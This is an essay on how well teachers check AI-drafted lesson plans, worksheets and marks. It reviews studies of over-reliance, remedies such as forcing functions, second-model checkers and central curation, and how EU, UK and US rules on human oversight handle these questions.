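Teachers disagree about whether the work they hand over to AI matters. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in an American district that had adopted AI early. One said that AI let her skip steps that were only "bureaucratic nonsense". Another felt that teachers should be able to come up with their own ideas, and asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?" A teacher loses little when AI formats a plan to suit an administrator. But if she stops working out why students confuse area with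 perimeter, she may lose the knowledge she needs to spot a bad explanation.

People can judge work that they could not produce. Editors improve novels they could not have written, and a teacher may recognise a dull discussion question without being able to think of a better one. Trainees can also learn to examine AI drafts more critically. *Pre-service Teacher Perceptions of ChatGPT for Lesson Plan Generation* (Kalenda, Rath and colleagues, 2024) found that 59 trainees thought less of ChatGPT's planning ability after a guided analysis of its lesson plans. This suggests that their first impressions had been too generous, though it does not prove that they could find specific faults.

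Other kinds of judging require doing the task. To check the answer to the jacket question, a teacher has to calculate the original price herself. She also needs feedback to improve. If she approves a hundred worksheets and never learns which ones contained errors, she may not get better at judging them.

### The teachers who gain most from Aila

The Aila trial shows a tension between helping new teachers now and developing their skill. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that teachers benefited most if they were newer to the profession or less confident in their knowledge of the subject or how to teach it. These teachers may also be the least able to spot faults. Teachers who were confident with technology also benefited more, and in the Greek marking experiment such teachers were more easily swayed by an AI's harsh mark.

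A new teacher can benefit from AI even if she checks it badly, because the lesson she would have planned alone may be worse. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | New teacher | Experienced teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in a lesson she plans alone | 3 | 0.5 |
| Faults in an AI draft | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the draft's faults she removes | 25% | 75% |
| Faults that reach students from the draft | 1.5 | 0.5 |

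AI halves the number of faults that the new teacher's students encounter, even though she misses three quarters of the faults in the draft. It doesn't reduce the number that the experienced teacher's students encounter, but it may save her time.

Suppose five years of planning her own lessons would have made the new teacher as good as the experienced one. If she works from AI drafts and learns nothing, her students will still encounter 1.5 faults per lesson in her sixth year instead of 0.5. If she learns from the drafts, she could have the early benefit without the extra faults later. A ten-week trial cannot show which will happen. The foundation advises schools to consider how far a tool encourages teachers to hand over all their planning, and how this could affect their expertise.

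Oak National Academy, which makes Aila, is more optimistic. *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?* (Benton, 2025), by one of Oak's own researchers, reports a survey and interviews with teachers already using the tool. Over half of those surveyed said it was making them think differently about how they plan, for example by including more checks for understanding and addressing common misconceptions. One science teacher with 26 years' experience liked that it had suggested a practical they hadn't come across before. A university teacher educator described letting Aila supply the basic ideas so that trainees could concentrate on criticising the plan.

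In the independent trial, by contrast, fewer than one in five teachers felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. The figures do not directly contradict each other, because Oak asked people who had chosen to use Aila, while the trial assigned teachers to use it and some hardly did. A teacher can also think differently about planning without changing it much. But Oak has an interest in a favourable answer, and neither survey tested whether teachers had become better or worse at planning or checking.

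### The study that is missing

No study has yet found that relying on AI weakens teachers' planning or checking skills, and none has followed teachers long enough to show that it doesn't. The concern rests on Bainbridge's argument, a disputed result from colonoscopy, and experiments with students. The small experiments with teachers are mostly evidence against it.

A direct study would follow new and experienced teachers for at least a full school year. Researchers could assign some schools to use AI freely for planning and ask others to plan without it. If new teachers would not accept a ban, researchers could let everyone use AI but ask teachers at half the schools to plan one lesson a week without it. That version would test whether a little regular practice preserves the skill.

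Every teacher would take two tests without AI, one in planning a lesson and one in correcting worksheets and plans with planted faults. Some of the worksheets would have no faults, so that teachers who change everything do not score well. For half of the material, teachers would have a textbook or answer key, to show whether an external standard makes up for any lost skill.

The researchers should run the tests before the year begins, at its end while teachers are still using AI for other lessons, and again after a few months without it. A drop that disappears by the last test would suggest a temporary loss of attention, while one that remains would suggest a loss of skill. If the AI group planned worse but found just as many faults, relying on AI would have weakened their ability to write plans but not their ability to judge them.

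Such a study could be a manageable size. Suppose teachers normally correct 60 percent of the planted faults, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between teachers. About 64 teachers in each group would then give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 50 percent. Studying new and experienced teachers separately would double that number, and assigning whole schools to groups instead of individual teachers would raise it further. Recruiting hundreds of teachers is possible, since the Aila trial recruited 464.

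## What makes checking more effective?

Schools that already use AI drafts cannot wait years for such a study, but they can try several ways to improve checking. A good method helps a teacher correct more faults without leading her to reject much sound material or taking much of her time. Few experiments have measured all three effects, and hardly any have involved teachers.

### Training and warnings

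In a few hours, a school can teach its staff that chatbots make mistakes and what to look for. This should help a teacher who underestimates how often her chatbot is wrong, but not one who knowingly skims to save time.

Training seems to change how people use AI more readily than it prevents errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after training in how to write prompts. After the training, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less often, so its advice improved, but errors still spread through the conversations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI lessons improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short course did not reduce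 over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The physicians in Pakistan whose diagnoses got worse with faulty advice had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, though they might have done even worse without it.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that most evaluations of AI courses for educators rely on self-reports, knowledge tests or interviews. They instead studied what 87 university educators did during and after an online course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The educators built 214 chatbots, which exchanged more than 17,000 messages with the educators themselves, their colleagues and other users. The educators' tests did not match how people used the chatbots. A school that wants to know whether training improves checking should likewise observe what teachers do, by giving them faulty worksheets to check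 before and after the course.

A specific warning that tells teachers where to spend five minutes checking is more useful than a general one, which may lead them to reject correct answers too. For example, reviewers of AI lesson plans in India found that multiple-choice questions often had errors in their answer options, so a warning could direct teachers to those.

### Committing to an answer first

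If reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's, they can compare the two. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Results for these three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

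| | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| AI, shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| AI, with forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on those questions than people with forcing. Forcing also did not improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. If that small loss is real, forcing becomes less attractive as AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 5 percent of the time, people would choose correctly about 69 percent of the time without forcing and 65 percent with it. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one.

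Participants also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. The benefit was larger for those who enjoy demanding mental work, who may need it least.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) raised the question of how well the method carries over to generated text, and the answer is still unclear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final judgement, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if group the most, but no group differed significantly from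 the one without questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers found that the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without questions. The abstract says that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this is true only compared with the what-if questions. Participants also saw the AI's draft before they answered any questions, so the experiment did not test committing to an answer before seeing the AI's.

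How long this takes a teacher depends on the task. With a maths worksheet, she has to cover the answer key and solve every problem, which amounts to a full check. With marking, she could mark six of thirty scripts before looking at the AI's marks. At four minutes a script, this takes 24 minutes instead of two hours. It shows whether the AI marks roughly as she does, though it won't reveal an isolated error in the other 24 scripts.

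Committing to an answer before reading the AI's may be most worth the time with lesson plans. Before reading an AI plan on equal rights, a civics teacher could spend a minute listing what the lesson must include. If her list includes the Americans with Disabilities Act and the plan does not, she will notice the omission, which she might have missed by reading the plan alone. But the method is only as good as her list, and it will not catch a misconception she shares with the chatbot.

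### Cues about reliability

Software can also show how reliable an output is, or highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. These cues take a teacher almost no time to read and could direct her attention to the parts that most need checking. But one design that Buçinca and colleagues tested displayed the AI's confidence level whenever it was low, and this worked no better than a plain explanation.

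Researchers need to measure how a cue affects the use of correct advice as well as wrong advice. A randomised trial in June 2026 considered both when it tested a two-part nudge on 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. Suppose a cue makes physicians reject 20 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 5 more of every 100 correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, then among 100 recommendations the cue prevents ten mistakes and causes two or three. If only one in ten is wrong, it prevents two and causes four or five. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make a cue look more useful than it would be in practice.

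Teachers may also assume that passages without a flag are safe. Suppose a teacher would catch 30 percent of the errors in a worksheet by skimming all of it. With flags, she catches 80 percent of the errors in flagged passages, where she looks closely, and 10 percent elsewhere. If the flags cover 70 percent of the errors, she catches 59 percent in total. If they cover only 20 percent, she catches 24 percent, which is fewer than she would catch without flags. In this example, the flags have to cover at least 29 percent of the errors to help. That may be difficult if they depend on the model's own confidence, because some models rarely decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge.

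### Drafts that are easier to check

Another approach is to make the draft easier to check. Farooq and colleagues, whose interviews in Pakistan showed how much teachers rely on textbooks and rubrics, propose that planning tools prompt for the exam board, grade, textbook and chapter before generating anything. The software would then show each question beside the textbook passage it came from. A teacher could compare the two in a few seconds instead of searching the chapter.

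Nobody has tested this design with teachers, but related experiments are encouraging. In the maze study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a highlighted route made errors easy to see. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong AI suggestions more, while clickable sources made them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones.

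The likely problem with showing a textbook passage beside each question is that a teacher will assume the two match. The display would also not show which parts of the chapter the questions leave out, but a tool could list those parts separately.

Asking for a shorter draft is simpler still. If the science teacher asks for six questions instead of twelve, she can spend twice as long checking each one in her five minutes, and the worksheet has about half as many places where a fault could occur. No experiment has measured how much this helps. It suits worksheets better than lesson plans, where a shorter draft may omit something the class needs, and the benefit is lost if she then generates a second worksheet to fill the time.

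A tool can also build on lessons that specialists have already checked, as Aila does. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) reports that Oak National Academy has more than 10,000 lesson resources, created by expert teachers who all review lessons against the same rubric. The Aila trial found no sign of lower quality, but it did not show that a new draft is better than the checked lesson behind it. Researchers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, according to the Education Endowment Foundation. A teacher with five minutes may do better to use the original lesson, because specialists have already checked its accuracy and she only has to decide whether it suits her class.

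### A second AI as checker

A teacher can also ask another chatbot to check the worksheet, which takes seconds. This helps more if the two systems make different mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often AI models make the same errors when picking the better of two responses, using examples with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail on the same items.

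If two models each have an error rate *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

share of items that both get wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two models each get 8 of 100 answers wrong and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on fewer than one answer, so the second model would expose more than seven of the first model's eight errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about five answers, and the second model would expose only about three of the first model's errors.

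Comparing two models' answers may work slightly better on a worksheet than this suggests. When a question has only two options, two models that are both wrong must agree, but on an open question they may give different wrong answers, which would alert the teacher. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors on multiple-choice questions with more options, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Models can also share errors when marking with a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even at high effort settings.

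A checker of a different type adds more independent information but may be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to about two independent judges to almost four. But on one of their two test sets, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

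A second AI is worth using if the teacher looks things up when the AIs disagree and does not treat agreement as proof. She can have it solve the questions without seeing the answer key, then compare its answers with the key. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) describes a school tool, Colleague AI, that reviews lesson plans against rubrics its developers created with practitioners, so that teachers can compare its judgement with their own. If the teacher scores the plan before she reads the AI's review, she also gets the benefit of committing to her own judgement first.

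### Central review

All of these remedies leave each teacher to check her own material. The alternative is central review, and the most detailed example is Shiksha Copilot, a lesson-planning tool for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. *Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool with 1,043 teachers and 23 reviewers, called curators.

A language model first drafted learning objectives from the state's textbooks, and curators with a degree in the subject corrected them. The model then wrote a lesson plan for those objectives, and a curator checked whether each part was accurate, clear and usable in a classroom with few resources. Software translated the finished plan from English into Kannada, the main local language, and another curator reviewed the translation. Teachers could then copy and adapt the plan.

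| | English plans | Kannada plans |
|---|---|---|
| Curated plans studied | 965 | 26 |
| Sections that curators edited | 4.1% | 94.4% |
| Copies that teachers made | 4,064 | 1,480 |
| Copies per curated plan | 4.2 | 57 |

The last row shows why central review is so efficient:

checking time per class = time for one careful check ÷ number of classes that use the material

If a careful check takes 30 minutes, it costs about seven minutes for each English copy and half a minute for each Kannada copy. The full check that took 160 minutes for every extra error stopped in the earlier cost-benefit example would cost each of 57 classes less than three minutes. (These figures assume that teachers made their copies from the plans in the study and taught each copy to one class.)

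The curators' work was also most useful where teachers would have had the most to fix. In the Kannada plans, the translation software had used the word for spectacles instead of mirrors in a science lesson, and many long sentences made little sense. In the English plans, 70 percent of the edits only changed formatting, so curators changed the content of just over 1 percent of the sections. But they had already rewritten many of the objectives. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the model had proposed little beyond definitions and left out image formation and types of mirror. Curators found that once they had corrected the objectives, the plan usually needed few changes. Checking a short list of objectives before the software writes the lesson may therefore be one of the least time-consuming ways to prevent omissions.

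The study used no planted errors, so it can't show what share of faults the curators caught. Individual curators edited between 0 and 17 percent of the sections they reviewed, and the variation between curators was nearly four times the variation between subjects. Some may have received cleaner drafts or made more formatting changes, but others may have missed faults. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and a missed fault can reach dozens of classes, so it would make sense for a second person to review at least a sample.

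Central review may also make teachers less careful. Suppose a draft contains one fault on average and a teacher working alone removes 40 percent of faults, leaving 0.6 per draft. If a central reviewer first removes 80 percent and the teacher then stops checking, 0.2 remain. But if the reviewer removes only 30 percent, 0.7 remain, and students are worse off than they were without central review. If teachers stop checking, central review helps only when the reviewer removes a larger share of faults than the teachers would have.

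A curator also cannot judge whether a lesson fits a particular class. The Shiksha plans came with beginner, intermediate and advanced material, but a sixth-grade maths teacher found that even the beginner level assumed number skills that students were still learning. Another maths teacher said of the AI that "it doesn't know the background of my students", and the same is true of a curator in another district. It makes sense for the curator to check accuracy and coverage, and for the teacher, who knows the class best, to check whether the level and examples suit her students and what they already know. This leaves the teacher with less to check.

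It is less clear whether the teachers in Karnataka checked their lesson plans. They edited only 1.5 percent of their copies on the platform. In interviews, they said they adapted the lessons in their heads or used other materials alongside them, and Dennison and colleagues conclude that the low figure does not mean blind trust. That is plausible, but nobody observed the lessons. Many teachers also used the plans partly to satisfy officials who require written ones, so they may never have taught some of them.

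### Reviewing the product

Independent curriculum review works on the same principle at a larger scale. Experts review a textbook once, and thousands of schools can use the result. EdReports does this for American curricula, but its scan of ten providers found no comparable quality review of AI features.

One obstacle is that reviewers are used to fixed materials such as textbooks, while an AI feature may produce a different worksheet for each teacher, so reviewers can examine only a sample. If they read 100 generated worksheets and find no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 3 percent. The result may also no longer hold when the vendor changes the model, and EdReports found that companies do not always disclose which model they use.

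The field also lacks shared terms for what AI features do, and vendors often support claims about those features with research on the product from before AI was added. Only one of the ten companies cited outside evidence about its AI tool's effect on student outcomes. Reviewers have paid more attention to privacy, safety and bias than to the quality of the teaching material. Common Sense Media had reviewed more than 2,800 education products for learning potential, but it paused those reviews in January 2026 to concentrate on AI risks. Newer projects, including one at Boston University, are starting to evaluate how individual AI tools affect learning, but they don't yet let districts compare products. A district that wants to do so would have to generate and check a sample of worksheets itself.

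### Planted errors, paid time and coordinators

A school can plant errors in some of its teachers' AI drafts to find out how well the teachers check them. The software would reveal each error when the teacher approves the draft, before any student sees it. This would give teachers feedback that ordinary checking rarely provides, and they might stay more alert because they would see errors more often. No study has tested this with teachers.

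The results would be too imprecise for judging individual teachers. If a teacher catches six of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Testing twenty teachers on five errors each would estimate the department's overall rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Ranking or punishing teachers based on the results would also encourage them to hunt for planted errors and neglect whether a lesson suits the class.

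Paid checking time addresses the shortage of time most directly. Farooq and colleagues recommend that education departments count comparing AI output with textbooks as part of a teacher's workload. Checking 20 items a week at six minutes each takes two hours. If five teachers of the same course share those items, each can check four for the group in 24 minutes. The department then acts as a small central reviewer whose members also know the students.

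However, the essay experiment and the British poll both suggest that people may not spend extra time on checking. A school that pays for checking should therefore specify both the hours and the task, such as solving every problem in the answer key.

A coordinator can do some of the checking. In one school that Farooq and colleagues studied, teachers submit AI-assisted material to a coordinator for review. But if 20 teachers each submit five plans a week and she spends six minutes on each, she needs ten hours a week. The researchers suggest that she review only the learning objectives for a term, since these affect every later lesson, while teachers compare question papers with the textbook themselves.

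When a coordinator or official has too much to read, the review can become a formality. Teachers in Karnataka had to submit written lesson plans even before Shiksha Copilot. One teacher with 18 years' experience told Dennison and colleagues that "we write and submit the same lesson plans each year just for records." Some officials insisted on handwritten plans, arguing that writing by hand makes teachers engage with the content. Teachers under that rule could use the AI-generated plan as a reference while writing their own.

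## Do rules that require a human reviewer secure real oversight?

A rule can produce paperwork without the work behind it, as the recycled lesson plans in Karnataka show. Rules that require a person to review AI output carry the same risk. Much depends on which of these a rule demands:

- presence: a person reviews or approves the output before it takes effect
- ability: that person has the information, skill, time and authority to find and fix faults
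- proof: someone shows that reviewers do find and fix them

If a rule requires only that a reviewer be present, the physics graduate satisfies it even if she approves the worksheet without reading it. If the rule requires that she be able to check the worksheet, her school can satisfy it by giving her a textbook, some training and half an hour. A rule that requires proof that such checks work can be satisfied only with a result, such as a test in which teachers like her corrected eight of ten planted errors.

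### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, concern "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

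Together these articles require a human reviewer and much of what that person needs to do the job well. Neither mentions time, and although "support" could include it, Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A school might therefore appoint a trained teacher, give her full authority and expect her to review thirty AI marks in ten minutes. Some organisations do less than that. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies the duty.

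The results of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters because providers can add on-screen warnings, but only the school can reduce the number of scripts a teacher has to mark.

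Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A strict regulator could still ask for such evidence, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test that a system meets the Act's requirements, which include effective oversight. Technical standards could also specify a test. A provider that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law, but most of those standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

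### Which school tools count as high-risk

The Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should get, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the second narrowly. An evaluation counts as high-risk if it contributes to a grade or qualification, but not if it only helps the student improve.

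| What the tool does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes marks for quizzes or exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses in deciding grades | High-risk |
| Averages marks that already exist | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Checks an exam the teacher has written for errors | Exempt, as an improvement to finished human work |
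| Tutors students or gives feedback for practice | Not high-risk |
| Writes lesson plans and worksheets | Not mentioned |

Lesson-plan generators are probably not high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include lesson planning. A tool that writes a whole exam might be high-risk if the marks count. It would not qualify for the exam checker's exemption, which applies because the teacher has already written the exam.

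General-purpose chatbots complicate this further, because the classification depends on the use the provider intends. If a school uses a chatbot to mark exams when the provider did not intend that use, Article 25 can treat the school as the provider and give it the provider's heavier duties.

The oversight rules will cover marking, which relatively few teachers use AI for, but probably not lesson material, which makes up most of the AI output they review. That is defensible, since a wrong grade can affect a student's future in a way that a wrong worksheet usually can't. But the rules also leave out most AI tutors, whose output no teacher reads before the student does.

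The rules do not yet apply to any of these school tools. A 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

On high-risk classification, the European Commission rejects the idea that a reviewer makes a system safe. It says a provider cannot escape that category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A marking tool that proposes final grades is high-risk whether or not a teacher approves each grade.

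### Data protection law and the nominal reviewer

Data protection law treats the reviewer in nearly the opposite way. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply when a human is meaningfully involved. Breaches can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects fully automated decisions with an €825 million fine for Uber.

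The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on 5 February 2026 new articles replaced Article 22's general prohibition with a more permissive system with safeguards, such as letting people ask for a human to review the decision. These safeguards still apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

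An organisation therefore has a reason to add even a nominal reviewer. EPIC, an American privacy group, warned the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, about the "simple loophole of a human pressing a button". The ICO has tried to close this loophole in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Reviewers must do this for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of their involvement. The guidance names awarding grades as a decision that may have significant effects.

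Suppose a teacher has 24 minutes to check thirty scripts that an AI has marked. She could mark six of them properly and accept the other 24 marks if hers agree with the AI's, or she could glance at all thirty for 48 seconds each. She would learn more from the sample about whether the AI marks as she does, but the ICO regards spot checks as insufficient because some people's decisions receive no review. Glancing covers every script, though it may not count as meaningful review either. The ICO's position makes sense for the other 24 students, each of whom has an interest in her own mark. To satisfy it, a school needs to give teachers more time or treat the marks as automated and offer the required safeguards.

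Recruitment in Britain shows how easily a reviewer's presence can be mistaken for real oversight. The ICO studied automated recruitment at more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because managers reviewed each candidate's score. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates. In its case study, a manager trained to review every score studies the "green" candidates but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The software therefore decides the outcome for the "red" candidates, even though the same manager uses human judgement on the "green" ones.

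An earlier ICO statement comes closest to requiring proof. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that a decision may still count as "solely automated" in law if the reviewer merely rubber-stamps the software's recommendation. Reviewers must be able to show that they really assessed the output. That is evidence of effort, but a teacher can assess thirty marks conscientiously and still miss most of the wrong ones.

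### England and the United States

England's rules for AI in schools mostly address suppliers. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026, covers tools for teachers as well as students. The standards on filtering, monitoring and cognitive development apply only to products that students use, which should, for example, report when a student asks them to do her thinking for her. Tools for teachers have to meet the standards on security, privacy, testing and governance, none of which requires suppliers to check whether teachers notice the tool's mistakes.

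Under one general requirement, suppliers must support any claims about their products with "robust and transparent evidence". So if a supplier claims that its lesson planner is safe because a teacher checks every plan, a school could reasonably ask for evidence that the checks work.

The department's separate policy paper on generative AI makes the person who produces a document, and their organisation, responsible for its quality. Oak National Academy takes a similar view of its planning assistant, Aila. In *Choosing AI for your school*, Urquhart (2026) writes for Oak that professional judgement sits "firmly with the teacher", but acknowledges that errors may go unnoticed, particularly by new teachers and those working outside their own subject. Oak therefore relies partly on the judgement of people who, by its own account, may miss errors, though it also filters content and bases Aila's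 plans on its curriculum.

*Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports that at least seven U.S. states legally require school districts to write AI policies, and that 36 education departments, including Puerto Rico's, have published guidance. Ohio, for example, required its public districts to adopt a policy by July 2026. Washington State's guidance recommends a "human, AI, human" sequence, in which a person starts with a question, uses the software, and then reflects on and edits the result. Neither state requires districts to measure how well teachers check AI output.

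American guidance may affect whether teachers use AI more than whether they check its output. A Louisiana principal told Langreo that state guidance lets teachers decide "whether I want to use this, not whether I can". This permission removes a source of anxiety, but it does not give teachers any more time to review what a chatbot writes.

| Rule | Presence | Ability | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Required | Required, with no mention of time | Not explicitly required |
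| UK data protection law, as the ICO's draft interprets it | Needed to avoid the rules on automated decisions | Needed for the same reason | A record of the review, but not of errors caught |
| England's product standards | Not required for teachers' drafts | Not required | Only for suppliers' claims |
| Washington State guidance | Recommended | Encouraged | Not required |
| Ohio law | Left to districts | Left to districts | Left to districts |

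None of these rules explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. A school could comply with every rule that applies to it without knowing what share of wrong marks its teachers correct.

### Green: oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials could overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human input. All depended on people being able to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green found little support in the research for the idea that they can. Studies show that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

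If that is right, the rules fail to protect people. Green then argues that they also make it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. An agency worried about a tool's errors or bias can require an official to approve each decision, which seems to address the worry even though the tool is no better.

Suppose teachers in a district give 3 wrong marks in every 100, and an AI marking tool gives 10. The district would not let the tool mark alone, but it buys the tool because it expects teachers to correct 80 percent of the errors, which would leave 2 in every 100. If teachers correct only half, 5 marks in every 100 are wrong. Students are then worse off than before, even though the review halved the tool's errors, because the district would not have bought the tool without the review.

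Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

His argument applies best when an institution is deciding whether to buy a system and would refuse it without a reviewer, as when a district buys marking software. It applies less well to a teacher who starts using a free chatbot on her own, because her decision didn't depend on a review rule. There is also little direct evidence of how often the promise of a reviewer changes a purchasing decision. The EdReports review found many references to human oversight in vendors' material, which suggests that vendors think it reassures buyers. A practitioner quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people see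 oversight as "a panacea".

### Elish: the reviewer absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a person in it, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

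One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. They received much of the blame, although the control room's design had misled them.

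Teachers are exposed to blame too. Farooq and colleagues note that if a question paper departs from the textbook, the error becomes the teacher's once the paper reaches the class. The teachers they interviewed had this responsibility even though Punjab's education department had issued no official guidelines on using generative AI.

How unfair it is to blame the teacher depends on how much control she had. If she had the textbook open and ten free minutes, it is fair to blame her for the mistake about the pulmonary artery. It would be unfair to blame her when a tool recommends harsher treatment for students with certain names, because she could not have detected the pattern from a single plan, however carefully she read it. Most cases fall in between, such as a wrong mark among thirty that she had to approve before the next lesson. The lawyers who filed invented citations had much more control,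 since they could have looked the cases up.

Blaming individual teachers can also hide the cause of an error. If a school treats each wrong answer key as one teacher's carelessness, nobody may notice that the same tool produced all of them. Article 26 of the AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring organisations to monitor how a system operates and report serious incidents to the provider. Some providers accept part of the responsibility without being legally required to. Urquhart, for example, writes that Oak is accountable for how Aila operates.

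### What can be said for the named reviewer

Defenders of these rules can reply that somebody has to answer for a decision, because a parent who thinks a mark is wrong needs a person who can explain it and change it. This is a good reason to name a teacher, but she need not take the blame for everything. She can answer complaints and correct marks, while the district answers for choosing the tool and the vendor for the tool's error rate. Naming a teacher also doesn't ensure that she will find errors before anyone complains, and few students are likely to complain about a generous mark.

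Teachers also have information about their students that is unavailable to the software and to outside testers. A teacher may see that a worksheet on family trees will upset a child who has just gone into foster care, a fault no benchmark would reveal. But this knowledge does little to help her catch a subtle error in chemistry or a bias that appears only across hundreds of outputs. It therefore supports giving her the final say over whether material suits her students, without relying on her alone for accuracy.

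The reply most relevant to safety is that even a hurried reviewer can stop serious faults. Suppose 100 AI worksheets contain two serious faults that would each waste 50 minutes of class time and 20 minor ones that would each waste one minute, for a total of 120 minutes. A teacher who catches both serious faults and four minor ones finds only 6 of the 22 faults but saves 104 minutes, or 87 percent of the total, so her catch rate would badly understate her value.

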